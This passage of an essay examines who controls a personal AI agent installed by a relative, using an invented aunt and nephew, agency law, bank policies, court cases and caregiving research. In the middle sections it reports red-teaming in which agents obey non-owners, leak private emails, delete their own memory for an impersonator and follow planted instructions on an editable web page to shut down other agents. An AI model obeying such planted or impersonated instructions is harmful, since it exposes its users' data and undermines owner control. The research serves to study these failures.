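Maria might ask the agent whether it reports on her to anyone. When a developer's instruction changes an answer, the model should normally tell the user that something is limiting it. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for miles, the model should mention that it can't use miles. But if the developer has marked an instruction as confidential, the model should neither confirm nor deny that it exists. OpenAI prefers a refusal to a lie in such cases, so Maria might get "Sorry, I can't help with that". A suspicious person would learn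 something from this answer, but Maria might just think the agent had misunderstood her.

### When the model can't tell who wrote a file

All these protections depend on the model knowing that the operator and the user are different people. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant in an API application can't know whether there is an end user apart from the developer. In many OpenClaw installations, the programmer who wrote the files also sends the messages. "Every Sunday, send a summary of the week's email to this number" can therefore look like a man asking for a summary of his own email. On Maria's server, the same words set up surveillance, and the text alone doesn't show the difference. A rule against using Claude against its users has no effect if Claude mistakes the operator and the user for one person.

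The files also don't show the model where each line came from. If MEMORY.md contains the line "Maria is happy for her nephew to see her bank alerts", Maria may have said so, her nephew may have typed it during set-up, or the agent may have inferred it from a grateful remark she made about him.

OpenAI tells its models to ask the user before doing anything with serious consequences when they can't be sure where an instruction came from. In one example, a user sends the assistant to a company wiki for new security procedures, and the page includes directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should stop and ask whether the user wants this. Asking Maria "Shall I send your nephew your bank alerts every Sunday?" would solve much of the problem. But the job runs in a separate session that reports to her nephew, so if the model asks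 its question there, he will answer it.

The rules may therefore work best against a careless schemer. A nephew who writes "don't let my aunt find out" has told the model that a second person is involved and that he wants to hide something from her. Claude should refuse that instruction, and a model following OpenAI's rules would at least have grounds to question it. If he leaves the sentence out, the report is just as secret, but the model has much less evidence that he is hiding it from her.

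### Orders from the wrong people

Shapira and colleagues tested whether agents can tell whom they should obey. In early 2026 they put six OpenClaw agents on isolated rented machines and gave them email, Discord, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

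The agents carried out many requests from people who had no authority over them. Two of them listed and transferred files for a researcher who wasn't their owner, without asking why. Another researcher invented a deadline and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis supplied it with the number and the bank details still in it.

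Ash also had trouble recognising its owner, Chris. When a researcher changed his display name to "Chris" in a channel where Ash had already refused him, Ash compared the account numbers and refused again. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash accepted him there, deleted the files that held its memory and character, and let him reassign administrative access.

In the case closest to the nephew's, a researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him for running the Discord server. It was on a web page he could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory. He later added invented holidays, each with instructions for the day. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server after he listed them as banned. A nephew could use a similar online page of "family rules" to change Maria's agent from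 his phone, without needing any of the keys that a friend would think to cancel.

The agents also refused some requests. One researcher tried to make an agent spread malicious instructions to other agents. He hid them in encoded text and in a picture, typed fake commands for switching off the safety settings, and wrapped requests in official-looking tags. The agent rejected every attempt, including more than fourteen variations on the tags. In other cases, agents declined to help fake an email's sender or to hand over their configuration files. Doug, one of the two Claude agents, refused to arrange for a stranger to meet its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

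Agents in the study tended to refuse what looked like an attack and comply with what looked like office work. This puts Maria at risk, because a weekly summary for a relative looks like office work. But the researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen, and didn't measure how often they do. They also gave the agents far more freedom than a careful installer would, and used an early version of OpenClaw with models that newer ones have since replaced.

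Shapira and colleagues define the owner as whoever first configures the agent and keeps administrative control. In Maria's case that is her nephew, so she is a non-owner. If an agent avoided the failures in the study by obeying only its owner, it would be no use to her.

Ash's behavior also showed how much weight an agent can give its owner's word. A researcher who was angry that Ash had published her name pressed it to delete her details and leave the server, and for over an hour Ash kept promising to go. Then Chris, its owner, told it the server was its own and it could throw out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Similarly, if Maria had spent an hour persuading her agent to stop the Sunday report, her nephew might restore it with one text.

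### The person with the app

Households faced a version of this problem earlier with thermostats, locks and voice assistants. For *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) interviewed 18 people about shared smart homes and also questioned them during their daily lives. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Participants raised few worries about privacy from one another, though Geeng and Roesner thought this might reflect who took part in the study.

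In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) studied residents who live with smart-home devices that someone else in the home set up and manages. They call these residents passenger users and the people who manage the devices pilot users. A pilot can keep his position without guarding it because he has the app and remembers why the hall light comes on at six. Everyone asks him when it doesn't, and each repair leaves him knowing more about the system than they do.

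Maria is a passenger in this sense, with the added disadvantage that she can't see some of what the agent does. People in a smart home can see that the hall light has come on, and can usually try the switch. Maria can ring the dentist herself if the agent botches her appointment, but the Sunday report has no effect she could notice.

### Too many authors

One difficulty with this view is that instructions last only as long as the people with access leave them alone. The neighbour could delete all of the nephew's files in an afternoon, so in that sense the nephew's control depends on the neighbour's neglect. But such neglect is common, and the neighbour can't delete a job he doesn't know about.

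The instructions may also determine less of what the agent does than this view suggests. Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to use the timers to pursue goals on their own, but the agents rarely did. They mostly waited for detailed directions from people, even when told to act independently. Scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, and the researchers think it conceivable that this contributed. But after they fixed their set-up, they still saw no such initiative unless someone had given explicit instructions. If Maria's agent behaves like that, most of what it does in a week begins with a message from her, and her nephew's files only affect how it does it. His choices would matter more if the agent did more unprompted.

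It is harder to identify the author, because there are several. The AI company is one of them. Quinn, another agent in the study, repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and the researchers traced this to the Chinese provider of its model. Whoever picked that model had, perhaps unknowingly, also decided which news Quinn could discuss. Maria's agent writes some of its own instructions, and Maria adds to them whenever she tells it to remember something.

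The agent also has settings that nobody chose for Maria. OpenClaw's maintainers let commands run without approval because that suits people who install their own assistants. Her nephew may never have seen this setting, and Maria doesn't know it exists. If she traced it to whoever wrote it, she would find a group of programmers who have never met her. That would explain why the agent doesn't ask before it acts, but it wouldn't give her anyone to complain to.

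## The view that the person served is in charge by right

On this view, Maria is in charge of her agent because the mailbox and the calendar belong to her and the agent writes to the dentist in her name. Its supporters compare her nephew's passwords to the spare key that a friend from the choir has so that she can water Maria's plants. The friend could use the key to read Maria's letters, but nobody would say that it makes the flat hers. Likewise, the nephew may act in Maria's accounts only because she agreed to it, and he loses that permission when she withdraws it, even if every login still works.

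The nephew's ability to read the database doesn't refute this view, which concerns what he is entitled to do. But the view does need an account of what Maria agreed to and how she can withdraw her agreement. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with both.

### Who the agent is in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. The agent doesn't have to be paid. Software can't be an agent in this sense, because the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

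If Maria has an agent in the legal sense, it is her nephew. Agency law fits some of the work he did that Sunday better than the rest. He was acting for her in her dealings with Google when he clicked "Allow" on its permission page, but he was arguably just doing a job for her, as an electrician would, when he typed commands on a server he rents. If he linked her accounts without asking her, he had no authority to do it.

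Actual authority covers what the nephew reasonably believes Maria wants when he acts, judging by what she has said and done. "Sort out my appointments" covers linking the calendar, but it would be hard to argue that it covers a secret weekly report on her health, money and visitors.

He also owes her loyalty, so he may not use her property or confidential information for his own ends. If the nephew learns from the report that Maria may leave her flat to a friend, and tries to talk her out of it to protect his inheritance, he has broken that duty. Maria could agree to the report, but her consent counts only if he has told her the facts that would affect her decision. A note in MEMORY.md that she is happy to share wouldn't be enough.

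An agent must keep records of the money and property he handles and account for them to the principal. He must also pass on facts she would want to know. These rules developed around cash and goods, but a list of every login, token and paired device would be a natural modern equivalent of those records.

The Restatement also restricts the appointment of subagents, people to whom an agent delegates his work. If the nephew moves abroad and wants to hand the server to a neighbour, he needs Maria's permission, express or implied, and he is responsible to her for what the neighbour does.

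### Authority can end before access does

Maria can revoke her nephew's authority whenever she likes, even if she promised not to. The revocation takes effect once he has notice of it. Telling him "I don't want you in my email any more" is enough, and she doesn't need a reason or a password.

Other people may not know about the dismissal. Suppose the nephew has rung the dentist for Maria for months, and she has always kept the appointments he made. She dismisses him on Monday, and on Tuesday he rings to book a treatment. The receptionist can still reasonably believe that he speaks for Maria, so the booking may bind her. This is apparent authority, which rests on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Under the Restatement, it can outlast actual authority, and ends when the outsider's belief is no longer reasonable.

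A token that still works has a similar effect. Google accepts the calendar token on Tuesday because someone agreed to it in the spring and nobody has cancelled it since. The receptionist might become suspicious if the nephew asked for something odd, and Maria could settle the matter with a phone call. But Google's system checks only whether the token is valid, so it would accept the token even after Maria had fallen out with her nephew. She therefore has to tell him to stop and also cancel the token. If she has only told him to stop, he still has access but no right to use it, and he is answerable to her for whatever he does with it.

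### If Maria loses capacity

Maria's informal permission can end when she most needs her nephew's help. Under the Restatement, if she loses the mental capacity to make decisions, his ordinary authority ends once he has notice of this, unless she has signed a document that keeps it in force.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides for such a document, the lasting power of attorney. Maria must make it while she still has capacity, and nobody can use it until the Public Guardian has registered it. Her nephew must act in her best interests when he uses it, and she can revoke it while she has the capacity to do so.

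The Act also presumes that adults have capacity. It requires capacity to be assessed separately for each decision, and an unwise decision alone doesn't prove that someone lacks it. So if Maria, at 74, misses dental appointments or makes a plan for her flat that her nephew thinks foolish, that doesn't give him authority over her email.

### What an unpaid installer owes

The nephew's duty of loyalty doesn't depend on payment. A court would probably expect less skill from a relative doing a favour than from a professional, though it might expect more if he had presented himself as an expert. He is generally free to stop helping, but his legal position would be weaker if he quit halfway through and left the gateway open to the internet.

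A stranger paid to install the software works under a contract. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a trader to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and an installer who leaves behind a remote connection the customer doesn't know about has arguably failed to do that. If he only installs software, he may not be the customer's agent in law, but he looks much more like one if he also links her accounts in her name.

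### Whether she may delegate to a machine

Even if Maria, rather than her nephew, has the right to control the agent, the services she uses may not let it act for her. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that services sometimes should. In their view, if a platform lets Maria log in and make a booking by hand, it should need a good reason to stop her from having software do it for her.

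The proposed right is narrow. Maria must be able to withdraw it, and the agent acts as her representative without becoming a new owner of the account. The agent can do only what she could do herself and has allowed. The right covers only her use of her account, so the agent's maker gains no claim of its own to the platform's data.

Platforms object that automated use can overload their systems, make fraud harder to detect and bypass their advertising. It can also expose other people's information. If an agent summarises Maria's messages, it reads what her friends wrote without their agreement. Zhang and Xu accept that this objection is stronger for a messaging service than for a shop. They also point out that a ban justified on safety grounds can protect a platform's existing business.

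They compare possible rules in an economic model with a user, an agent's maker and a platform. Each party invests before the three bargain over the gains. The model divides those gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which the parties could join.

Suppose the user, the maker and the platform can create gains worth 12 together, but the platform has a veto and nobody gains anything unless all three take part. The Shapley value of each is then 4. If the law protects delegation, the user and the maker might secure 6 without the platform's agreement. Their Shapley values then rise to 5 each and the platform's falls to 2, so the user and the maker have more reason to put work into the agent.

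An unconditional right creates a different problem, because the maker of a careless agent doesn't bear all the harm it does to the platform or to other people. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certification. A platform couldn't refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met standards for authorisation, security and auditing, but it could refuse agents that didn't meet them. Their simulations support this compromise, but they use assumed values rather than estimates from a real dispute.

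The model leaves out the installer. In the model, the user designs the workflow, specifies her preferences and monitors the agent, but in Maria's case her nephew does most of this. A certified agent might ask for explicit authorisation and get it from him while he is logged in as her.

### The banks' answer

In October 2026, large US banks rejected the idea that a customer's permission is enough to give an outside agent access to an account. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts. A spokesperson told Hong (*‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026) that JPMorgan still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect accounts to other companies' services.

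Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, relying largely on unnamed sources, that banks had already found agents inside accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a login, which most banks forbid because their rules require people to log in to their own accounts themselves. Mills told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had simply given a username or password to an agent the bank hadn't vetted. Some agents, however, seemed to act without any instruction from the user. Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, although its spokesperson said it hadn't seen rogue ones on its platforms.

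Mills reports that most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it. Such access would let Maria's agent check her balance but not pay a bill. The German bank Scalable Capital goes further and lets AI models place trades, but the user must approve each trade and the models can't withdraw money. Meta, which launched a personal agent called Muse in September, is developing a protocol for agents to identify themselves and get the customer's permission.

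Bank of America emailed its customers to ask them not to share their logins with AI assistants. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* that customers who choose to give an agent access could be responsible for the consequences, subject to consumer protection law. By late November, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported similar warnings from other major banks.

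Regulation E, an older US rule on electronic payments, can leave a customer responsible for transfers made by someone she no longer trusts. A transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the person who made it her means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If Maria gave her nephew her bank login and now wants him to stop using it, she has to tell the bank as well as him to protect her money. The rule is written about a person, so it is less clear how it applies when an AI agent makes the transfer on its own.

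### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US appeals court has considered who is acting when an agent uses a customer's account. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can shop on Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that it wouldn't authorise this. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, a step that would have let Amazon identify and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025 (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

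Amazon won at first. On 9 March 2026, a district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken federal and California hacking law by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order while it heard the appeal.

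On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity and receives navigation instructions, but the customer's own browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the customer is the one who accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

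The judges limited their decision to hacking law and to the facts before them. In a footnote, they also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. This dispute could matter because the August ruling depends on which machine contacted Amazon. The case is still undecided. Amazon also began blocking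 Muse, and it now relies on contract law in both disputes.

The August ruling somewhat supports the view that the agent's acts are Maria's. But Ropes & Gray warn that a different technical design might lead to a different result, and Maria's agent runs on a server that her nephew rents and that contacts Google directly. A court that asked who was using the tool might decide it was Maria when she asks about the dentist, but her nephew when his Sunday report runs.

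If Maria is in charge by right, she may also have to answer for an agent that follows files she has never read. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where the ruling leaves users if Perplexity isn't responsible, and whether Amazon could sue them instead.

### When continued access becomes unlawful

Suppose Maria lets her nephew into her mailbox to repair the agent, and he reads her solicitor's letters out of curiosity. He has probably broken his duty of loyalty, but he may not have broken US hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to open information doesn't exceed his authorised access by opening it for a bad reason. If she had allowed him into only one folder and he got into another, the hacking case against him would be stronger.

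The nephew faces much greater legal risk if he uses the Gmail token after Maria has clearly told him to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from Facebook, even though Facebook's users had given the company permission. The Perplexity ruling distinguished that case without overturning it.

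Suing him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could still be difficult. Rijo notes that Amazon had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and an aunt may lose no money when he reads her letters. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law that protects stored email, doesn't have that threshold.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 doesn't require financial loss. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control it and has no consent from someone who is. A plain message from Maria would make it hard for her nephew to claim that he thought he still had permission.

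The old conversations on his server are a harder case. He rents the machine, so under US law he can argue that nobody has withdrawn his authorisation to use it. The British Act refers to control over access to data as well as programs, so Maria could argue that she decides who reads her conversations, though he could reply that the person who runs the server decides that.

It is also unclear how the Act applies to scheduled jobs. If Maria agreed to the Sunday report in May and withdrew her consent in June, her nephew may have done nothing since except leave it running. The Act's test is what he knew when he caused the computer to act, and a court would have to decide whether he did so in May or on each Sunday.

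### A right she doesn't know she needs

Maria can't withdraw permission for a report she has never heard of. Under agency law, her nephew must disclose it, but he is the person with the most reason not to.

The services can't do much to warn her. When her nephew enters her password, the bank sees a valid login. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer authorised one. If the bank blocks every agent it detects, Maria loses the one she wanted, and her nephew may still be able to log in as her by hand.

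If she finds out and objects, she may have trouble proving that her nephew carried on. Google may have some record of the access, but the agent's own logs and list of scheduled jobs are on a server where he can edit them. She may also decide not to object, because he is the person she rings when the gateway breaks. She has a legal right to dismiss him, but the law doesn't provide anyone to replace him.

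## The view that a trusted helper should keep access

If Maria dismissed her nephew, the agent might keep running for weeks. Then the gateway would stop, and she could neither log in to the server nor repair the assistant. To a carer, this is the main danger, because Maria still needs the help she asked for and her nephew can't give it without access.

### Help that is never quite finished

*Technology Caregiving* (Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira, 2026) reviews 36 studies of how older adults get help with everyday digital tasks, such as paying bills or logging in to a patient portal, and argues that this help is closer to care than to IT support. Unlike a support desk, which closes the ticket once it has dealt with a fault, a carer looks after a person who keeps needing help, partly because the technology keeps changing. *Hidden Heroes* (2026), a survey for LINK, the UK's cash machine network,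 includes the experience of a woman who set up online banking for someone with mobility problems. They had to start again after an update moved things around in the app. OpenClaw changes so often that it probably needs more of this work than a banking app does.

An agent also needs watching when nothing has broken. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines a delegation failure as an agent departing from what its user expected when handing over the task, and looks for ways to oversee agents without supervising them constantly. Maria would notice if she missed the dentist again, but she probably couldn't find out that the agent had relied on an old note in its memory instead of the dentist's latest email. Her nephew might be able to, if he could still read the logs and the memory file.

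But a helper's access can prolong the dependence that justifies it. Webster and Ryan, in *Social media by proxy*, compared three people who helped older relatives with social media and a librarian who helped members of the public. The librarian tried to teach people to manage alone because she or he might see them only once. The family helpers expected to give the same help again and didn't teach. The sample is tiny, and two of the family helpers were helping someone with dementia, for whom lessons may have been unrealistic. Maria doesn't have dementia, and she could learn to read a list of scheduled jobs, though perhaps not to repair a gateway.

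### How common this kind of access is

Many people already have this sort of access to someone else's bank or medical account. Foong, Zakaria and colleagues surveyed 657 US adults between December 2022 and February 2023 for *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States* (2025), using a commercial panel that matched the national population. About 49% (320 people) had ever helped another adult with such accounts. Of these, 261 had helped with financial accounts and 248 with medical ones, including 189 who had helped with both.

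The researchers then classed proxies as formal if they had a joint bank account, a medical caregiver account or a separate login from the institution, and as informal if they had helped without any of these. They treated "unsure" answers as "no".

By this test, 89 people were informal proxies for financial accounts and 89 for medical accounts, about a third of the proxies in each case. Since 32 people were in both groups, 146 had been an informal proxy for at least one kind of account, or 46% of all the proxies and 22% of everyone surveyed. Foong and colleagues estimate that there are about 18 million informal proxies nationally, which seems too low. Roughly 250 million Americans are 21 or over, the survey's age range, and 22% of them would be about 55 million.

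The 18 million may refer to a smaller group, the 7% or so of the sample who had used an account informally while its owner was absent. "Informal" also covers milder conduct. About half of the informal proxies knew the owner's username and password, but around three in ten had helped with a login without knowing the password. A nephew who sits beside his aunt while she types is an informal proxy, and so is one who logs in as her when she isn't there. A daughter who has a joint account counts as a formal proxy even if she normally uses her mother's password.

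Most helpers gave trouble with the technology as the reason. The most common reason, given by 118 financial and 120 medical proxies, was that the owner wasn't used to the device. Many also said that the owner found the task too difficult (94 in each group) or that the app was hard to use (89 and 97). Fewer cited physical or cognitive limitations. Many of these account owners may therefore be like Maria, who knows what she wants but can't get the software to do it. That is a reason to help her, but not to let the helper make her decisions.

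Proxies tended to be younger, male and better educated. People who had given physical care were much more likely to be proxies. Formal proxies outnumbered informal ones by about two to one overall, and by about three to one among women aged 60 and over.

Foong and colleagues asked about people's whole lives, so the 49% counts anyone who has ever helped, not just those helping now. A man who once paid a bill for his father counts the same as a woman who has run her aunt's accounts every week for years. Respondents could also tick several methods without saying which person each one was for, or whether a separate login had replaced a shared password. The answers can't show whether helpers lost access when they stopped helping, which is what Maria most needs to know about her nephew. The account owners weren't asked whether they had agreed to the access. The researchers add that people may under-report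 informal access because it looks bad.

Two other surveys found that password sharing was common. Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers (2022), in *Unofficial Proxies*, surveyed 42 Canadians who helped older adults with banking. According to Foong and colleagues, 28% had formal access, while 59% knew the older person's login details. The sample is too small for a national estimate. A UK replication, *Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'* (2025), also found that most help went through unofficial routes such as shared logins.

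In LINK's larger survey, YouGov questioned 849 UK adults who had helped someone with banking or money in the previous year, though the sample isn't nationally representative. Of these helpers, 54% had no formal authority to help. The most common method, used by 49%, was to sit with the person and let them log in themselves. But 26% said the person shared passwords or security codes with them, and 17% used their own device to log in on the person's behalf.

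Formal authority doesn't seem to stop people sharing passwords. Among helpers without formal authority, 19% had the person's passwords or codes. LINK's totals imply about 34% for the rest, nearly all of whom had some authority. The figure may be higher because these helpers do more, or look after people who can do less. LINK also found that people with a lasting power of attorney were more likely to use the other person's passwords, and suggests that banks' digital services don't give attorneys a good way to access accounts.

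The best evidence for the carer's view is that 62% of LINK's helpers said they were the only person helping, and 44% worried that the person they helped might struggle to manage money without them. Helpers may overestimate how much others need them, but if even half are right, a rule that removed every helper after set-up would leave many people without help they need.

### When two people share one login

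If £200 leaves Maria's bank account and she can't remember why, the bank's records can't show whether she sent it or her nephew did, using her password. A dishonest helper could take advantage of that, particularly with someone who knows she forgets things.

The confusion is bad for honest helpers too. A woman in LINK's survey worried that the person she helped would tell others the PIN and that she would get the blame. A man took over from a neighbour's previous helper, who had died, and discovered that the neighbour had lost a lot of money to a scam and was paying for somebody else's TV licence and Amazon account. He doesn't say who arranged those payments, and if the neighbour had shared his login, the bank might not have been able to tell.

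It is hard to tell how often shared logins lead to theft. *Password sharing is common for older adults* (Latulipe and Havens, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 6.8% of older adults worldwide have experienced financial abuse. Foong and colleagues cite a US study in which 5.2% had been financially abused by a family member within a year. Neither figure shows how many of the abusers used a shared password, since a relative can also steal cash or pressure someone into signing a cheque.

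Carelessness may be more common than theft. *Towards Inclusive Design for Privacy and Security Perspectives from an Aging Society* (2020) describes younger relatives who gave older ones poor security advice. One recommended building a password from the parent's identity card or phone number, and another kept his own passwords in his phone's contact list. When several relatives help, it is also hard to keep track of what each has done.

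Carers reply that they share logins because services offer nothing better. Latulipe and Havens largely agree. They think most helpers are honest, and that older adults share banking passwords because banks offer no better way to let someone help. They have tested a proxy account. The Fitzhugh's *Password sharing is common for older adults* explains that this gives the helper a separate login, so the bank and the customer can see who did what.

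This is a good defence of the helper, but blaming the bank's design doesn't make the money any safer. The defence is also weaker when a service offers a proper role and the family keeps using the password out of habit. Foong and colleagues doubt that formal access would be enough by itself. They want services to monitor proxies as well, and they cite research in which patients avoided disclosing sensitive matters if a proxy could see the whole record. A separate login would show Maria what her nephew had read, but he might still read things she wanted to keep private.

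### How families divide control

Some helpers do much more than log in. Northwestern University's *A New Challenge For Caregivers* (2016) describes focus groups that Anne Marie Piper and her colleagues held with 20 people caring for someone with dementia or a similar condition. The carers guided people through tasks, found photos and games for them, posted updates for friends, and protected them with spam filters and stricter privacy settings. The researchers proposed that if someone disclosed a password or card number, the system should hold the transaction until the main carer had reviewed it. Piper acknowledged that such ideas raise the question of who controls a person's online life, which her focus groups could answer only from the carer's side.

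*Upside and Downside Risk in Online Security for Older Adults* (Mentis, Madjaroff and Massey, 2019) reports interviews with both partners in six married couples where one partner had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. Nobody had cut off their partner's internet access altogether, but the amount of control varied widely. The last column of the table is an inference about how each approach might look with Maria's agent.

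| Approach | What the couples did | A rough equivalent for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering | A husband sat beside his wife whenever she was online | Her nephew gets a copy of every message |
| Selective access | He left only the programs she used in easy reach on her desktop | He removes tools he thinks she doesn't need |
| Acting for the person | A wife asked her husband to check email and Facebook and show her the family news | He gives the agent its instructions and tells her the results |
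| Checking | A husband chose the flights, then his wife checked the booking and paid | She gives the instructions and he approves payments |
| Automation | Couples relied on automatic bill payments and saved passwords | Fixed rules handle her routine bills |
| None | Two couples had added no safeguards yet | He repairs the gateway and leaves the rest alone |

Mentis and her colleagues compared these choices to care after a fall. A wheelchair prevents another fall, but someone who never walks loses strength. They thought hovering and selective access sacrificed too much privacy and independence for the safety they provided. They took a more favourable view of the husband who handled his wife's email, mainly because she had asked him to, even though he had taken over more of her online life. By that standard, whether Maria's nephew should have access could depend on whether she asked for it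 or he decided on it alone.

All of the couples had a lawyer, a will, a power of attorney and instructions for medical care, but most had no long-term plan for passwords or internet access. One wife held all the passwords and had emailed a list to her sister and children in case she fell into a coma. Her husband did not know his own passwords. Webster and Ryan found a similar gap in Britain, where two family helpers had powers of attorney but no agreement, even an informal one, about online accounts.

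Couples may also believe they share decisions when they don't. All ten couples interviewed for *The Illusion of Choice in Discussing Cybersecurity Safeguards Between Older Adults* (Mentis, Madjaroff and colleagues, 2020) wanted to decide things together, but the researchers found no safeguard that a couple had chosen jointly, though a few couples were planning to hand over the online work gradually. One husband had set an alarm on his wife's phone for 8:45, and she asked him what it was every morning when it went off.

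Judging by the ages, the dates of diagnosis and some of the quotations, the six couples in the 2019 study are among the ten in the 2020 study, so the two studies cover ten couples in total. The researchers also interviewed the partners together. This helped people who were searching for a word, but it would have made it awkward for a wife to say that her husband controlled too much.

Mentis and colleagues attribute the lack of joint decisions mainly to a lack of options. After a mishap, a couple could usually only wait to see if it happened again or stop the activity. One husband spent about six months ringing Amazon because his wife, who loved puzzles, kept buying things on her Kindle by accident. Amazon eventually blocked purchases, but this would have blocked free puzzles too, because Amazon treated them as purchases. He had worked hard to preserve her independence, but she now needed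 him to type in a password for each free puzzle.

People who dislike a helper's involvement may not say so openly, so a helper who hears no complaints can't assume that all is well. For *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2025), Lee, Deshields and colleagues interviewed ten older adults on low incomes who reported cognitive decline, each together with an unpaid helper, three times over about three weeks. The older adults kept control by choosing who helped with what, and they hid from their adult children how much help they were getting. Many also gave up some everyday tasks to spare their helpers the work.

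### What changes when the helper maintains an agent

These studies are about people who help others with their accounts, so applying them to someone who maintains an AI agent takes some inference. The differences between the two kinds of help seem to strengthen the case for having a helper but also make his access more intrusive.

A person who helps with banking is usually there when something happens. If he pays the gas bill, he can notice that it has doubled. In LINK's survey, 65% of helpers spent no more than two hours a month helping, and much of that was checking balances and making payments. Maria's agent keeps working the rest of the month. It can answer the wrong email on Tuesday and act on the reply on Wednesday, before anyone has looked. If Maria can't check its work, somebody else probably should, and her nephew is the obvious person.

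But to check that work, he has to read what the agent read. Even a ten-minute check on why it moved an appointment may take him through months of Maria's conversations, while her bank's website would show him only a list of payments.

The agent also undermines the way Lee and colleagues' participants kept some control, which was to divide tasks among different helpers. Maria could once ask a friend from the choir to drive her to the solicitor and let her nephew deal with the dentist, and neither would need to know about the other's errand. If she arranges both through the agent, it stores them in one memory on her nephew's server. She could keep the solicitor visit out of that memory by arranging it by phone, but only if she first realised that the agent would store it there.

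Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira draw on an older theory of care, which holds that only the recipient's response reliably shows that help met a need. Maria can at least complain if her nephew pays the wrong bill from her bank account, but she can't respond to an agent setting she has never seen. He could spend every Sunday evening improving the agent and still be wrong about what she wants.

An agent also makes it harder to tell who did what in a shared account. When an email goes out from Maria's account, she may have written it, her nephew may have sent it while logged in as her, or the agent may have sent it on instructions from either of them. An honest nephew should want a record that shows which of these happened, since the family will suspect him first.

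The nephew may not want the job for ever, either. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which the main carer tended to end up maintaining care technology, so a system meant to save effort could create more of it. Half of the helpers in their own study reported some cognitive decline, and one was 83. If the nephew moves abroad, falls ill or loses interest, Maria is at risk because nobody else has access to the agent or knows how it works. The carer's argument that she mustn't be left without help therefore also supports having a second helper.

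How much access Maria's nephew should have may change as she gets older. Lee and colleagues describe research by Chang and others on whom an agent appears to work for. Older adults expected an agent to support their independence in early cognitive decline, but imagined it gradually siding with the carer later on, to lighten the carer's load and help with difficult decisions. Maria could accept such a change in advance and say what should trigger it. If she leaves that to her nephew, his own judgement that she can no longer manage will give him more control over her agent.

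## The view that any installer may be an adversary

In a second invented example, Elena is looking for work, and her husband offers to set up an agent to answer recruiters and keep track of her interviews. He installs it on a computer he owns, pays for the model and connects her email and calendar, much as Maria's nephew did. He also wants to know who she talks to and whether she is planning to leave him.

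Most security measures are designed to stop a stranger who has to break in. Elena's husband doesn't have to, because he typed in the passwords at her request. Researchers on intimate partner abuse want designers to treat whoever set up a device as a possible attacker, because an abusive installer starts with access that a hacker would have to work for. They don't claim that most installers are abusive.

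### Four categories of abuse

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) examines how abusers use phones and online accounts. Working with New York City's office for combating domestic violence, the researchers held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, mostly case workers, social workers and lawyers. All the survivors were women, and all but one had stopped living with the abuser. The paper describes 27 types of attack in four categories. The last column of the table is an inference about Elena.

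| Category | What the abuser does | What it might mean for Elena |
|---|---|---|
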